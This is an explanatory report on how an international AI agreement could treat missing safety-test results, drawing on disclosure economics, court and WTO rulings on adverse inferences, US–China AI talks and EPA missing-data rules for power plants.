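# Adverse-inference rules and mandatory reporting templates in an international AI agreement

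## What silence in a safety report can mean

An AI safety test checks whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or is inclined to. Testers might ask a model for help making a nerve agent and have chemists grade its answers, or put it on a practice computer network and count how many machines it breaks into. The companies that build the models run most of these tests, and some governments run their own. An international agreement on AI would probably make each state responsible for the testing inside its borders, so it would have to tell the other parties which models had been tested and what the results were.

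The natural unit for such a report is the test run, meaning one execution of a defined safety test on one identified version of an AI model. Developers keep retraining and adjusting their models, so a result for the spring version may not hold for the autumn one. A report on a run could give the version, the test, the date, the number of attempts and the outcome, such as 14 successful break-ins in 200 attempts. It could also lack one of these items, or the state could send no report on the run. Other states then have to decide how to interpret the missing information, and the drafters of an agreement have to decide whether to specify that interpretation in advance.

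### Four explanations for a gap

If a safety report omits a test result, the state may not have run the test. It may have had no laboratory able to do so, or it may have spent the money on something else, or someone may have preferred not to know the result.

A developer that leaves a test result out of its report may have run the test and learned little. If the model refuses every question about nerve agents, the testers can't tell whether it lacks the chemistry knowledge or would supply it to a user who asked more cleverly. Test software also sometimes crashes partway through a run, and a handful of attempts may be too few to support any conclusion.

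The state may have left out a result because it was bad. This is the explanation that worries the other parties, and a bad result gives the state its clearest motive to stay silent.

Silence can also mean that the result was harmless but the state had a reason to keep it secret. Publishing the test questions would let developers train future models on the answers. Publishing a military model's score, even a reassuring one, would let rivals learn that the model exists and roughly what it can do.

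These explanations overlap. If a model writes out a workable recipe for a pathogen, its owner has a bad result to report and also a very good reason to keep the transcript secret. An outside reader sees the same empty field in all four cases. How suspicious the reader should be depends on how common each case is and on what a state in each position would choose to do. Economists have studied such choices for more than forty years, mostly among sellers and company managers.

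### The unraveling argument

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it, but may also say nothing. They concluded that saying nothing doesn't help the seller, because buyers reason that a seller with good news would have shared it, and so lower their estimate of the product.

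The argument also applies to safety results. Suppose a test gives one of five equally likely scores, 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, where 100 is the safest. Every state has run the test and can publish its true score or stay silent, but can't publish a false one. Each state wants other states to think as well of its model as possible. The value of silence is the score that readers expect from a silent state.

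If every state stays silent, readers assume each has the average of the five possible scores (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100), which is 50. This underrates the states with 75 and 100, so they publish. The silent states now have 0, 25 or 50, and readers lower their estimate to the average of those scores, 25. The state with 50 then does better by publishing, which lowers the estimate to 12.5, so the state with 25 publishes too. Only the state with 0 stays silent, and readers who have followed this reasoning are right to treat silence as a score of 0.

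This process is called unraveling. Suspicion of silence pushes every party except the one with the worst result to disclose, even though no law compels them to. The process doesn't need several meetings or reporting years, because a state that foresees the whole chain will publish its 25 on the first day.

The argument rests on some demanding assumptions. If they all held for AI safety tests, an agreement would have little need of rules about missing results. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) states two of them, that disclosure is free and that readers know the silent party holds the information. The example also depends on readers being suspicious, states being unable to fake a score, and every state wanting a good one. The last assumption is less safe for states than for sellers, because a government might not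 mind if a rival overestimated what the government's own models can do to a computer network.

### When the state may have no result

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that readers know the discloser has information. In his model, a manager sometimes has news and sometimes has none, and a manager without news can't prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one with no news.

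The five scores show how much difference this makes. Let q be the chance that a state has no result, either because it ran no test or because the test was inconclusive. Readers have no reason to think such a state's model better or worse than average, so they would expect 50 from it if they could identify it. They can't, and have to average it together with the states that are hiding something:

value of silence = [q × 50 + (1 − q) × (sum of hidden scores ÷ 5)] ÷ [q + (1 − q) × (number of hidden scores ÷ 5)]

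Take q = 0.5, and suppose that states with scores of 0 and 25 hide them. The numerator is 25 + 2.5 = 27.5 and the denominator is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the expected score of a silent state is about 39. A state with 25 therefore does better by staying silent, while a state with 50 does better by publishing. No state gains by switching, so the unraveling stops there.

With q = 0.1, more states publish. If only a state that scores 0 hides its result, the expected score of a silent state is 5 ÷ 0.28, or about 18. A state that scores 25 therefore does better by publishing, and only the worst score stays hidden.

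| Chance that the state has no result | Scores that stay hidden | Value of silence | Share of silent states that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 0 | about 18 | 64% |
| 50% | 0 and 25 | about 39 | 29% |

A state with 25 gains by hiding when the proportion is above one in six and by publishing when it is below. The state with 50 always publishes, because even one hidden zero pulls the value of silence below 50.

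In the table, states with bad results benefit from the existence of states with no results. At q = 0.5, a model that scored 0 is treated as if it had scored 39. This hurts states that have nothing to hide, because a state that honestly ran no test should get 50 on the evidence but gets 39. When untested states are rare, it gets only 18, since most of the other silent states are concealing a zero. Any way for an honest state to show it had no result would help that state and expose the states that are concealing theirs.

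Dye's model takes q as given, so chance alone determines who has a result. Models in which the state chooses whether to test give different predictions.

### Secrecy, cost and age

The fourth explanation for a gap, a harmless result that has to stay secret, amounts to a cost of disclosure. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, fit this case and Dye's into one equation. Write P for the value of silence, x for the score and c for what it would cost the state to disclose. The state discloses when x − c is at least P, so the silent are those for whom x is less than P + c, and

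P = the average of x among all cases where x < P + c.

If c is always zero, this is the unraveling argument. If c is zero for some states and infinite for the rest, it is Dye's model, because a state that can't disclose behaves just like one with nothing to disclose. The arithmetic above therefore covers secrecy too. If half of all states are under an absolute duty of secrecy unrelated to their scores, the best estimate of a silent state's score is again 39. If secrecy applies more often to bad results than to good ones, as the pathogen example suggests it might, the estimate should be lower.

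A moderate cost has effects of its own. Suppose every state has a result, but publishing it gives away information worth 30 points. Go through the rounds again from universal silence. The state with 100 publishes, since 70 is better than 50. The state with 75 follows, since 45 is better than the new average of 37.5. The state with 50 would end up with 20 against a silence now worth 25, and it stays quiet. Three of the five scores remain hidden, including one that is perfectly middling. (There is a second stable outcome, in which the 50 is published and silence is worth 12.5. Bertomeu and colleagues give reasons for expecting the outcome in which silence is worth more.)

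Bertomeu and colleagues also tested their account on company managers' published earnings forecasts. Many of those forecasts contained bad news, which the classical models rule out, and they estimated that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely between firms. Nobody has comparable data on governments. But if disclosure costs vary that much among firms in a single market, a reader will have trouble guessing them for a foreign ministry.

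A safety report may also omit how old its information is. In Shrestha and colleagues' model, parties can prove, at some expense, how recent their information is. Those with fresh information do so, while those with sufficiently stale information stay silent, and readers can't tell the silent parties apart. When information can grow old without limit, any expense prevents full disclosure. The result is purely theoretical, but it suggests treating a score without a date or a version as a partial gap, because the score may well describe a model that the developer has since replaced.

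### Whether readers are suspicious enough

In all of these models, readers draw the correct conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports a laboratory test of whether people do.

Their game closely resembles the example with five scores. One participant, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could show the number to another participant, the receiver, or leave the message blank, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, and senders earned more the higher the guess. Participants played 45 rounds with changing partners. Every sender had a number, and showing it was free, so the conditions for unraveling all held. In theory, a receiver who saw a blank should have guessed 1.

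In practice, senders showed the high numbers and often held back the low ones. Receivers lowered their guesses when they saw a blank, but on average still guessed higher than the hidden numbers. The senders who held back most were those who predicted high guesses. Their predictions were accurate on average, so hiding a low number was a sensible response to the receivers they faced. Play moved towards the theoretical result only when participants learned the hidden number after each of many rounds.

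Suppose every state has run the safety test, but readers credit a silent state with a score of 30. States that scored 0 or 25 then stay silent. Their average score is 12.5, so readers overrate them by an average of 17.5 points and never find out.

It is debatable how far this applies to governments. The participants were playing for small sums, while a state has analysts whose job is to distrust its rivals and who may well be too suspicious. The role of feedback does seem to carry over. A government that misreads a blank field in another state's report will rarely learn what belonged there, let alone get that feedback 45 times in a row.

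Even perfectly rational readers can disagree about how to read silence, because its right value depends on q, and nobody outside a state knows its q. One government may think there is a 50% chance that its ally had no time to test, and read the gap as a 39. Another may be sure that the tests took place and read the same gap as close to 0. Both readings are defensible, so a state deciding whether to publish a 25 can't tell how others will score its silence. It may reasonably withhold the result and hope that friendly governments will be generous.

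### Three rules that would fix the meaning

An agreement could specify how to treat missing information instead of leaving readers to interpret it, and this report studies three ways to do so. A default presumption counts a missing item as unfavourable until the party shows otherwise. A reporting template is a fixed list of fields that a party must complete for each test run. A penalty for omission punishes a party for leaving a required field empty, for example with a fine or the loss of a right under the agreement.

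The default presumption resembles an older courtroom rule, the adverse inference, which is a conclusion drawn against a party because it failed to produce evidence it could have produced. A judge decides whether to draw an adverse inference after the fact, whereas a default presumption is set before anyone has run a test, so a state can know the consequences of a gap in its report when it decides whether to leave one.

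Such a presumption removes the incentive to hide a score only if it treats silence as the worst possible result. In the five-score example, if the agreement counts silence as 39, every state with a 0 or a 25 will stay silent. If it counts silence as 20, only states with a 0 will. The argument for presuming the worst doesn't depend on clever readers or on anyone's estimate of q. The drawback is that a state that ran no test drops from 50 to 0, even though its model is as likely to be safe as any other, and so does a state with a perfect score that it can't reveal.

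A template can soften this if it lets states enter a permitted reason code, such as "not run" or "withheld as confidential", instead of leaving a field blank. The codes distinguish between possible explanations for a missing result, and they replace silence with a statement that could later prove false. On their own they don't overcome Dye's objection, since a state with a score of 0 can write "not run" as easily as it can leave the field blank. Other parties need a way to check the code, or at least a penalty large enough to make a false one risky.

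### Where diplomacy stands

No AI agreement in force appears to contain a rule of this kind. The talks between the United States and China come closest to the subject, but they concern incidents more than test results.

When President Trump visited China in May 2026, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On September 20, just after meeting Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, as ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported.

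*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on September 25 that Trump and Xi Jinping's summit in Washington had ended without a formal AI agreement. Hours later, the White House issued a fact sheet announcing a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Both governments confirmed the channel the next day, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). The understanding has no published treaty text. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. Seven weeks later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that public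 statements still left open who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

Bessent said on November 10 that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be less than exchanging test results. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for coordination on safety while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Afterwards, Bessent singled out one achievement, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The two presidents are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed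 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, requires its parties to report periodically on how they apply it, but it has no rule on what to infer from a missing report. Researchers' draft AI treaties are not legally binding.

Public accounts of the US–China alert channel do not define what the absence of an alert means. In practice, almost every day will pass without one, and each side will assume that nothing has happened on the other side because it has no way of knowing that an alert was due. A presumption against the silent party requires a reporting duty that lets other states tell when a report is due, such as a requirement to submit a result for every model by a certain date. Washington and Beijing have announced no such duty.

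## How courts and tribunals treat missing evidence

Judges had to decide what missing evidence meant long before economists modeled silence. English-speaking lawyers usually begin with *Armory v Delamirie*, a London case of 1722. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn its value. The apprentice took out the stones while pretending to weigh it, and the goldsmith offered the boy three halfpence. The boy refused and asked for the jewel back, but the apprentice returned only the empty socket.

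Nobody at the trial could say how good the missing stone had been. Chief Justice Pratt told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced it and showed that it was of lower quality, they should presume it was the finest jewel that would fit the socket and award its price. This is close to giving a state a safety score of 0 when it does not report. But the goldsmith could have ended the presumption at any time by producing the stone, and the size of the socket limited what the jury could presume.

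Lawyers now call this conduct spoliation, which covers the destruction, alteration or loss of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. The remedy is often an adverse inference, but modern judges require much more than the absence of the evidence before they allow one.

### What a judge has to find first

Laura Zubulake sued her former employer, the Swiss bank UBS, in New York for sex discrimination and retaliation. UBS handed over about 100 pages of email, although Zubulake had about 450 pages herself. Employees had deleted relevant messages, and some backup tapes had disappeared. In a series of opinions, Judge Shira Scheindlin set out the conditions for an adverse inference. The party that lost the evidence must have controlled it, had a duty to preserve it at the time of the loss, and had a culpable state of mind. The evidence must also have been relevant, meaning that a reasonable jury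 could find that it would have helped the other side.

In 2003 Judge Scheindlin held that UBS had breached its duty to preserve evidence, but she refused Zubulake's first request for an adverse inference because Zubulake hadn't shown that the lost messages would have supported her case. By 2004 UBS had recovered some of the deleted emails, which gave a better idea of what the others might have contained. Scheindlin found that the bank had destroyed evidence deliberately and let the jury draw the inference. The jury awarded Zubulake $29.3 million.

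In American federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit is under way or reasonably foreseeable. Joseph's *Rule 37(e)* (2015), a guide to the law, explains that a party that broke some other record-keeping rule hasn't necessarily breached this duty. Breaking the other rule can still suggest intent if the party knew of it and normally followed it. An AI developer has no foreseeable lawsuit from which to date a duty to keep test logs for foreign governments, so an agreement would have to specify when that duty begins.

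Courts can draw an adverse inference against a party that controlled missing evidence, even if it did not possess it. Joseph describes the case of NTL, a company that went bankrupt while investors were suing it and emerged as two companies. One took on the lawsuit, and the other took the business and all the documents. The second company then upgraded its computers and erased much of the stored data. The court drew the inference against the company facing the lawsuit, because a contract gave it access to the documents and because it would have been unfair to let a restructuring defeat the investors' claim. Courts have also held litigants responsible when they stopped paying a storage firm and the firm deleted their data, and when a litigant's husband destroyed a hard drive. A test limited to possession would make it easier for governments to avoid the inference, because private companies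 hold most AI test records and a ministry could truthfully say that it had none.

It is hard to prove that a destroyed document was relevant, because somebody has to show what it contained when nobody can read it any more. Judges therefore presume relevance more readily when the destruction was more deliberate or the evidence was more central to the case.

### Why intent came to matter

American appeals courts disagreed for years about how guilty a state of mind they required before drawing an adverse inference from lost evidence. The court that covers New York held in *Residential Funding Corporation v. DeGeorge Financial Corp.* (2002) that ordinary negligence could be enough, and several others took a similar view. The argument for that position is that it is fairer for the careless party to suffer from the loss than the innocent one. But companies operating nationwide couldn't know which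 standard would apply to them, and they spent heavily on keeping everything.

An amendment to Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has governed lost electronic data since December 2015. Allman (2024) describes it as a single, uniform standard. A judge first asks whether the party should have kept the data because of a lawsuit, whether it lost them by failing to take reasonable steps, and whether anyone can restore or replace them. If a copy turns up elsewhere, the inquiry ends. Otherwise, if the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge may go further only if the party acted "with the intent to deprive another party of the information's use". In that case, the judge may presume that the data were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide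 the whole case against that party.

In a note reproduced in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*, the committee that drafted the amendment reasoned that people who destroy evidence to keep it out of court probably do so because it is bad for them. Evidence lost through carelessness, even gross carelessness, could have favoured either side, and a jury that presumes the worst about it may reach a verdict it would not have reached had it seen the evidence. Even when a judge finds intent, the severest measures are optional, and the committee advises against them when the lost information was unimportant or a milder remedy would do.

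The amendment covers only lost electronic data. If a party still has a document and won't produce it, judges can still give the traditional instruction about missing evidence. The older case law still applies to physical objects, and Joseph calls a 2001 decision the classic example. A man sued General Motors over a defective car but failed to preserve it, so the company never had a chance to test it. Although he may only have been careless, the appeals court upheld the dismissal of his claim because the company had no way to defend itself.

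That ruling places the risk of missing evidence on the party that could have prevented the loss. This justification doesn't depend on any belief about what the car would have shown, so it differs from inferring that the missing evidence was probably unfavorable. An AI agreement could use the same justification where a test log is other states' only evidence of what a model did.

### "May" and "must"

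Scheindlin told the jury that it was "permitted, but not required" to infer that the missing evidence was bad for UBS. Under the amended Rule 37(e), a judge can also instruct the jury that it must presume this. Criminal courts are more cautious. In the United States, a jury may not hold a defendant's silence at trial against him. In England, a 1994 law lets a jury draw an inference from a suspect's failure to mention a defence when questioned, but the jury can't convict on silence alone.

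A default presumption in an AI agreement would be a "must", meaning that the tribunal has to presume the worst when evidence is missing. The five-score example from the previous section shows why this differs from a "may". Suppose a state thinks there is a 40% chance that the tribunal will presume the worst and assign a score of 0, and a 60% chance that it will ignore the gap and assign the average score of 50. The state's expected score if it stays silent is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 50 = 30, so a state with a score of 25 does better by hiding it. That state would prefer to publish only if it thought the chance of the worst being presumed was above 50%.

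Discretion lets a judge excuse a state for missing evidence if its laboratory burned down. A mandatory presumption can do the same if it lets the state prove the fire, and the state then knows in advance what it will have to prove.

### How much a gap proves

Bayes' rule gives the logic of the inference. How far a new fact should change a belief depends on how likely that fact would have been if the belief were true, compared with if it were false.

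Suppose there is a 20% chance that a party's evidence is bad. A party destroys bad evidence 60% of the time. Good evidence disappears only 10% of the time, because nobody has a reason to get rid of it. Out of 100 such parties, 20 have bad evidence and 12 of them destroy it. The other 80 have good evidence and 8 of them lose it. So 12 of the 20 missing records were bad:

P(bad, given that it is missing) = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 60%

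The disappearance raises the chance that the evidence was bad from 20% to 60%, because bad evidence is six times as likely to disappear as good evidence. If both were equally likely to disappear, the chance would stay at 20%, however suspicious the disappearance looked.

Accidental loss brings the two rates closer together. If the 10% is all accidental and accidents strike good and bad records equally often, parties must be destroying five-ninths of the bad records that survive accidents to reach the 60% figure. The table keeps that fraction fixed and changes only the accident rate.

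| Rate of accidental loss | Chance that bad evidence goes missing | Chance that good evidence goes missing | Chance that missing evidence was bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 1% | 93% |
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 30% | 69% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 78% | 50% | 28% |

Parties are just as dishonest in the bottom row as in the top row, but a court can infer almost nothing about them from a missing record. This is similar to Dye's result that states with bad scores can hide among states that have no scores. With an accident rate of 1%, even a reader applying no presumption would assume that a missing record was unfavorable to the party. This suggests that an agreement might gain more from making accidental losses rare, for instance by having an independent body hold a sealed copy of every test log, than from making the presumption harsher.

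The American amendment excluded negligence on the same logic. If a judge knows that a flood destroyed the server, the loss was equally likely whatever the server held, so it doesn't change the chance that the evidence was bad. A sceptical lawyer might be less sure about neglect, since carelessness can be a choice. A laboratory that expects an embarrassing result has less reason to pay for backups, so its careless losses may include more bad results than good ones. Nobody has measured how strong that effect is.

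Several missing records can be stronger evidence against a party than one. Suppose a party should have kept two separate records of the same dangerous behaviour, and both are missing. If the losses were independent and each multiplies the odds that the records were unfavourable by six, those odds rise from 1 to 4 to 6 to 4 after the first loss and 36 to 4, or 90%, after the second. If both records were on the same flooded server, the second loss adds no further evidence.

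Whether 60% is enough depends on the court. In an American civil trial, a party normally has to show that its version is more likely than not, so 60% would be enough. Courts that judge states have required much more.

### Inferences against states

The International Court of Justice decides legal disputes between states. Under Article 49 of its Statute, it may call on a state to produce any document, and it must take formal note of a refusal. The Statute specifies no further consequence, and the Court has no police to search for the document.

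The Court's first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946 and more than 40 sailors died. Britain couldn't show who had laid the mines, and Albania denied knowing about them. The Court said that a state's exclusive control of its territory often prevents the victim from getting direct proof, and that such a victim should have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". It concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, because Albania had kept a close watch on the strait and experts had found that lookouts on the coast would have noticed anyone laying them.

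Lawyers cite *Corfu Channel* for liberal inference against states. A state can fairly be said to have exclusive control over the data centres on its soil, so the case seems a promising precedent for AI, though the judgment sets strict limits on inference. The Court said that territorial control did not by itself shift the burden of proof, and that inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. When Britain refused, on grounds of naval secrecy, to produce the orders for its ships' voyage, the Court held that it could draw no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves suggested.

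The limits mattered more in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the war of 1992–95. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995, and Bosnia wanted to prove that Serbia was responsible for genocide. The records of the Supreme Defence Council, which commanded the Yugoslav army, might have shown what Belgrade knew and ordered. Serbia had produced copies with passages blacked out. It said that the council had classified those passages as a military secret and that the government considered them a matter of national security.

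In December 2005 Bosnia asked the Court to call for the documents, and it later narrowed its request to the blacked-out passages. In February 2006 the Court declined to call for them "at this stage of the proceedings". It left open the possibility of asking later but never did. Bosnia then argued that Serbia should bear the burden of proof on whether the killers' acts counted as Serbia's own, or that the Court should at least draw its own conclusions from the missing text.

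The International Court of Justice dealt with this argument in one paragraph of *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), usually known as *Bosnia v Serbia*. The Court observed that Bosnia had made ample use of extensive documents from other sources, especially the public records of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Bosnia had also called a British general to testify about the links between Belgrade and the Bosnian Serbs. The Court said it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions, but it did not draw any. It found that Serbia had broken its duties to prevent and punish the genocide at Srebrenica, but did not find that Serbia had committed genocide or been an accomplice to it.

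The Court's position has some merit. It required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges this grave, both of the crime and of Serbia's link to it. An inference that made Serbia's guilt 60% or even 90% likely would not have met that standard. The point about other sources is weaker, because the blacked-out passages could have contained evidence that was in no public record.

In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* (2007), Al-Khasawneh called the Court's explanation "worse than its failure to act". He argued that the withheld passages could reasonably have been expected to shed light on the two central questions in the case, intent and Serbia's responsibility. He also pointed out that Article 49 requires the Court to note a refusal, but that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion instead. In his view, a refusal should normally shift the burden of proof or allow the more liberal inference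 that the Court had promised in *Corfu Channel*.

A technical answer to Al-Khasawneh is that Serbia never refused a request from the Court, because the Court never made one. But he also thought that the Court should have demanded the documents, and the answer does not help Serbia's side on that point. If a party's silence has consequences only after a tribunal asks for evidence, a tribunal can avoid a confrontation by not asking.

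### Trade disputes

Trade tribunals have had more practice dealing with missing evidence. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel of experts hears each dispute between governments. An Appellate Body reviewed the panels' rulings until December 2019, when it lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments.

In *Canada–Aircraft* (1999), Brazil complained that Canada's export credit agency was subsidising sales of Canadian regional jets with cheap loans. The panel asked Canada for the terms of one deal. Canada refused, arguing that Brazil had to make out a case first and that the panel's procedures for protecting business secrets were inadequate. The Appellate Body rejected both arguments, because a government can't judge whether its opponent has a case, and because Canada had itself proposed most of the secrecy procedures and had asked for the same ones on appeal.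 Under the rules, a member "should respond promptly and fully" to a panel's questions. The Appellate Body read "should" as imposing a duty, because otherwise any government could control the fact-finding by refusing to answer.

The Appellate Body also confirmed that every panel may draw adverse inferences from a refusal. It explained that such an inference is a conclusion reasonably supported by the known facts, including the refusal itself, and not a punishment. Its members wrote that they "might well have concluded" that the withheld information would have hurt Canada's case. Yet they left the panel's finding of "not proven" in place. Brazil had offered no evidence that the loan was cheaper than a market loan, and the panel had acted within its discretion when it decided that the refusal alone didn't make up for that. Canada therefore won the point despite breaking a duty without a good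 excuse, although Brazil remained free to bring a new complaint. In a later dispute, *US–Wheat Gluten*, the Appellate Body called a refusal "an important fact" for a panel to weigh, according to the WTO's index of its rulings, but it remained one fact among several.

Governments had already written a firmer rule for some disputes. Annex V of the WTO's subsidies agreement applies when one country says that another's subsidies have caused "serious prejudice" to its trade. Every WTO member must cooperate in gathering the evidence. If a government doesn't, the complaining country can present its case using the evidence it has and the facts of the non-cooperation, and the panel may complete the record from the best information otherwise available. The panel also "should draw adverse inferences from instances of non-cooperation". This comes close to an instruction if "should" is read as the Appellate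 Body read it in *Canada–Aircraft*. As a safeguard, the official who helps gather the evidence advises the panel on whether the requests were reasonable and how hard the parties tried to comply, and the panel must consider that advice.

The weak point of the Annex V procedure was how it started. In a dispute over American support for Boeing, the European and American governments couldn't agree to begin the procedure. According to the WTO index, the panel declined to use its general powers to make up for their disagreement. In 2012, when the dispute was more than five years old, the Appellate Body ruled that the procedure should begin automatically on request once a panel exists.

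National officials apply a related rule before any case reaches the WTO. If a government suspects that foreign subsidies are making imports cheaper, it can investigate and then charge an extra duty to offset the subsidies. Its officials send questionnaires to the exporters and their government. If either doesn't answer, Article 12.7 of the subsidies agreement allows the officials to decide on the "facts available". Under American law, if a company hasn't cooperated to the best of its ability, officials may also choose among those facts in a way that is adverse to it.

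In *US–Carbon Steel (India)* (2014), the Appellate Body limited this practice. Officials may use the rule to replace missing information and reach an accurate result, but not to punish non-cooperation. Suppose a steel company won't say how much it saved by buying iron ore from a state-owned mine. Officials could use the savings of a similar company that did answer, but they couldn't pick the largest subsidy they had ever found in the country just to punish the company. They may consider the company's silence when they weigh the evidence, but they have to explain why the chosen fact is a reasonable substitute. The American statute itself survived the challenge because India hadn't shown that it forced officials to go beyond this limit.

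A dispute over Canadian glossy paper concerned what counts as missing evidence. American officials had asked exporters an open-ended question about any other government assistance. When they discovered assistance that a company hadn't listed, they treated the omission as non-cooperation and presumed the assistance to be a subsidy. A WTO panel ruled against the practice in 2018, as Inside Trade's *WTO finds U.S. wrongly applies adverse facts available in win for Canada* reported. The United States appealed, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the ruling in 2020, with one member writing separately. Under the ruling, officials couldn't simply assume that whatever a company had left out was information they needed. The case is a good argument for a reporting template with defined fields, since a company can't easily tell what it has omitted when it was never told what to include.

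Requiring accuracy creates a problem for an AI agreement. In the earlier example where half of all states have no result, a tribunal that followed *US–Carbon Steel (India)* would use the accurate figure of about 39, which is too generous to make states publish bad scores. To do that, the rule has to be harsher than the evidence about an average silent state justifies. The rule would then act as a deterrent, which the Appellate Body said "facts available" must not be. The next section discusses how to choose a figure for that purpose.

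### What the text of an agreement would have to say

Each of these tribunals could draw an adverse inference but was reluctant to do so against a state. Drafters who want a missing result to have a definite consequence therefore can't rely on a general power of this kind. They would have to write that a missing result "shall" count as unfavourable, and that the purpose of the rule is to make states report. Without a stated purpose, a tribunal might well treat the presumption as a rough guess at what the result would have shown, and soften it whenever the guess looked unfair.

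The duty to keep and report a record should begin when a test run begins, even if no one has requested the record. Serbia never had to refuse a request because the Court never made one, and a state with a bad test result would hope for the same. The duty should also cover records held by private developers, and the state should be responsible for those records. If a dispute needs a fact-finding procedure, one party's request should be enough to start it.

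Requiring proof that a state intended to destroy evidence would defeat the rule. Zubulake could show what UBS employees had done because a judge could order the bank to search its tapes and make its staff testify. No foreign government will get that kind of access to a defence ministry. It makes more sense for the state that lost the records to show that the loss was innocent, since it has evidence such as server logs or a fire brigade's report. A time limit and a short list of acceptable proofs would help honest states do this quickly.

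An agreement needs a separate procedure for secret evidence. Britain withheld naval orders and Serbia blacked out military minutes, and neither was penalized. An agreement could let a few cleared inspectors read a withheld result and confirm only whether it passed, so that a state with a harmless secret could rebut the presumption without publishing it. A state that refused this procedure would have a much weaker excuse for withholding the result, as Canada did when it rejected procedures that it had largely proposed.

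The consequence of missing evidence must also match what the gap can prove. A presumption that a state has broken the agreement or lied about a weapon may lead a tribunal to demand fully conclusive evidence and find that silence isn't enough. A presumption that one model has failed one test requires less proof. Other states could treat the model as dangerous until the missing result arrived, without a finding that its owner acted in bad faith. The presumption should still go no further than the worst result that the known facts allow. In the goldsmith's case, the jury could set that limit by measuring the socket.

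## Replacing missing data with a pessimistic value

Since 1995 the US Acid Rain Program has required coal-burning power plants to hold a permit, called an allowance, for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emit. Most coal plants measure the gas in their chimneys continuously. When a monitor breaks down or fails a quality check, the plant keeps running without valid readings. If the program counted emissions during those hours as zero, a company could save money by unplugging the monitor.

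The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore makes the plant enter a substitute value for any missing result. Section 75.33 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations fixes that value in advance, so nobody has to decide whether the plant did anything wrong.

### The power-plant schedule

The substitute value depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability, which is the share of the plant's operating hours with valid data. Under eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*, the plant recalculates availability every hour over its last 8,760 operating hours, or a year of non-stop running. Losing 438 hours of data in that period reduces availability to 95%, losing 876 hours reduces it to 90%, and losing 1,752 hours reduces it to 80%.

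The tiers for sulphur dioxide come from eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*.

| Availability | Substitute for a short gap | Substitute for a longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours just before and after | The 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
| 90% to below 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours just before and after | The 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
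| 80% to below 90% | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | The same |

The 90th percentile is the level that only a tenth of the readings exceeded. The maximum potential concentration is an estimate of the most sulphur dioxide the plant's chimney gas could contain. Plants originally calculated it from fuel samples, since the sulphur in the gas comes from the fuel.

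Suppose a monitor fails for 30 hours. Readings from the hours on either side average 400 parts per million (ppm), the 90th percentile is 520, the 95th is 560, the highest recent reading is 700 and the maximum potential is 2,000. The plant runs steadily, and at 400 ppm it would emit 100 tons during the gap.

| Availability | Substitute | Tons reported | Allowances needed beyond the likely 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
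| 96% | 520 ppm | 130 | 30 |
| 92% | 560 ppm | 140 | 40 |
| 85% | 700 ppm | 175 | 75 |
| 75% | 2,000 ppm | 500 | 400 |

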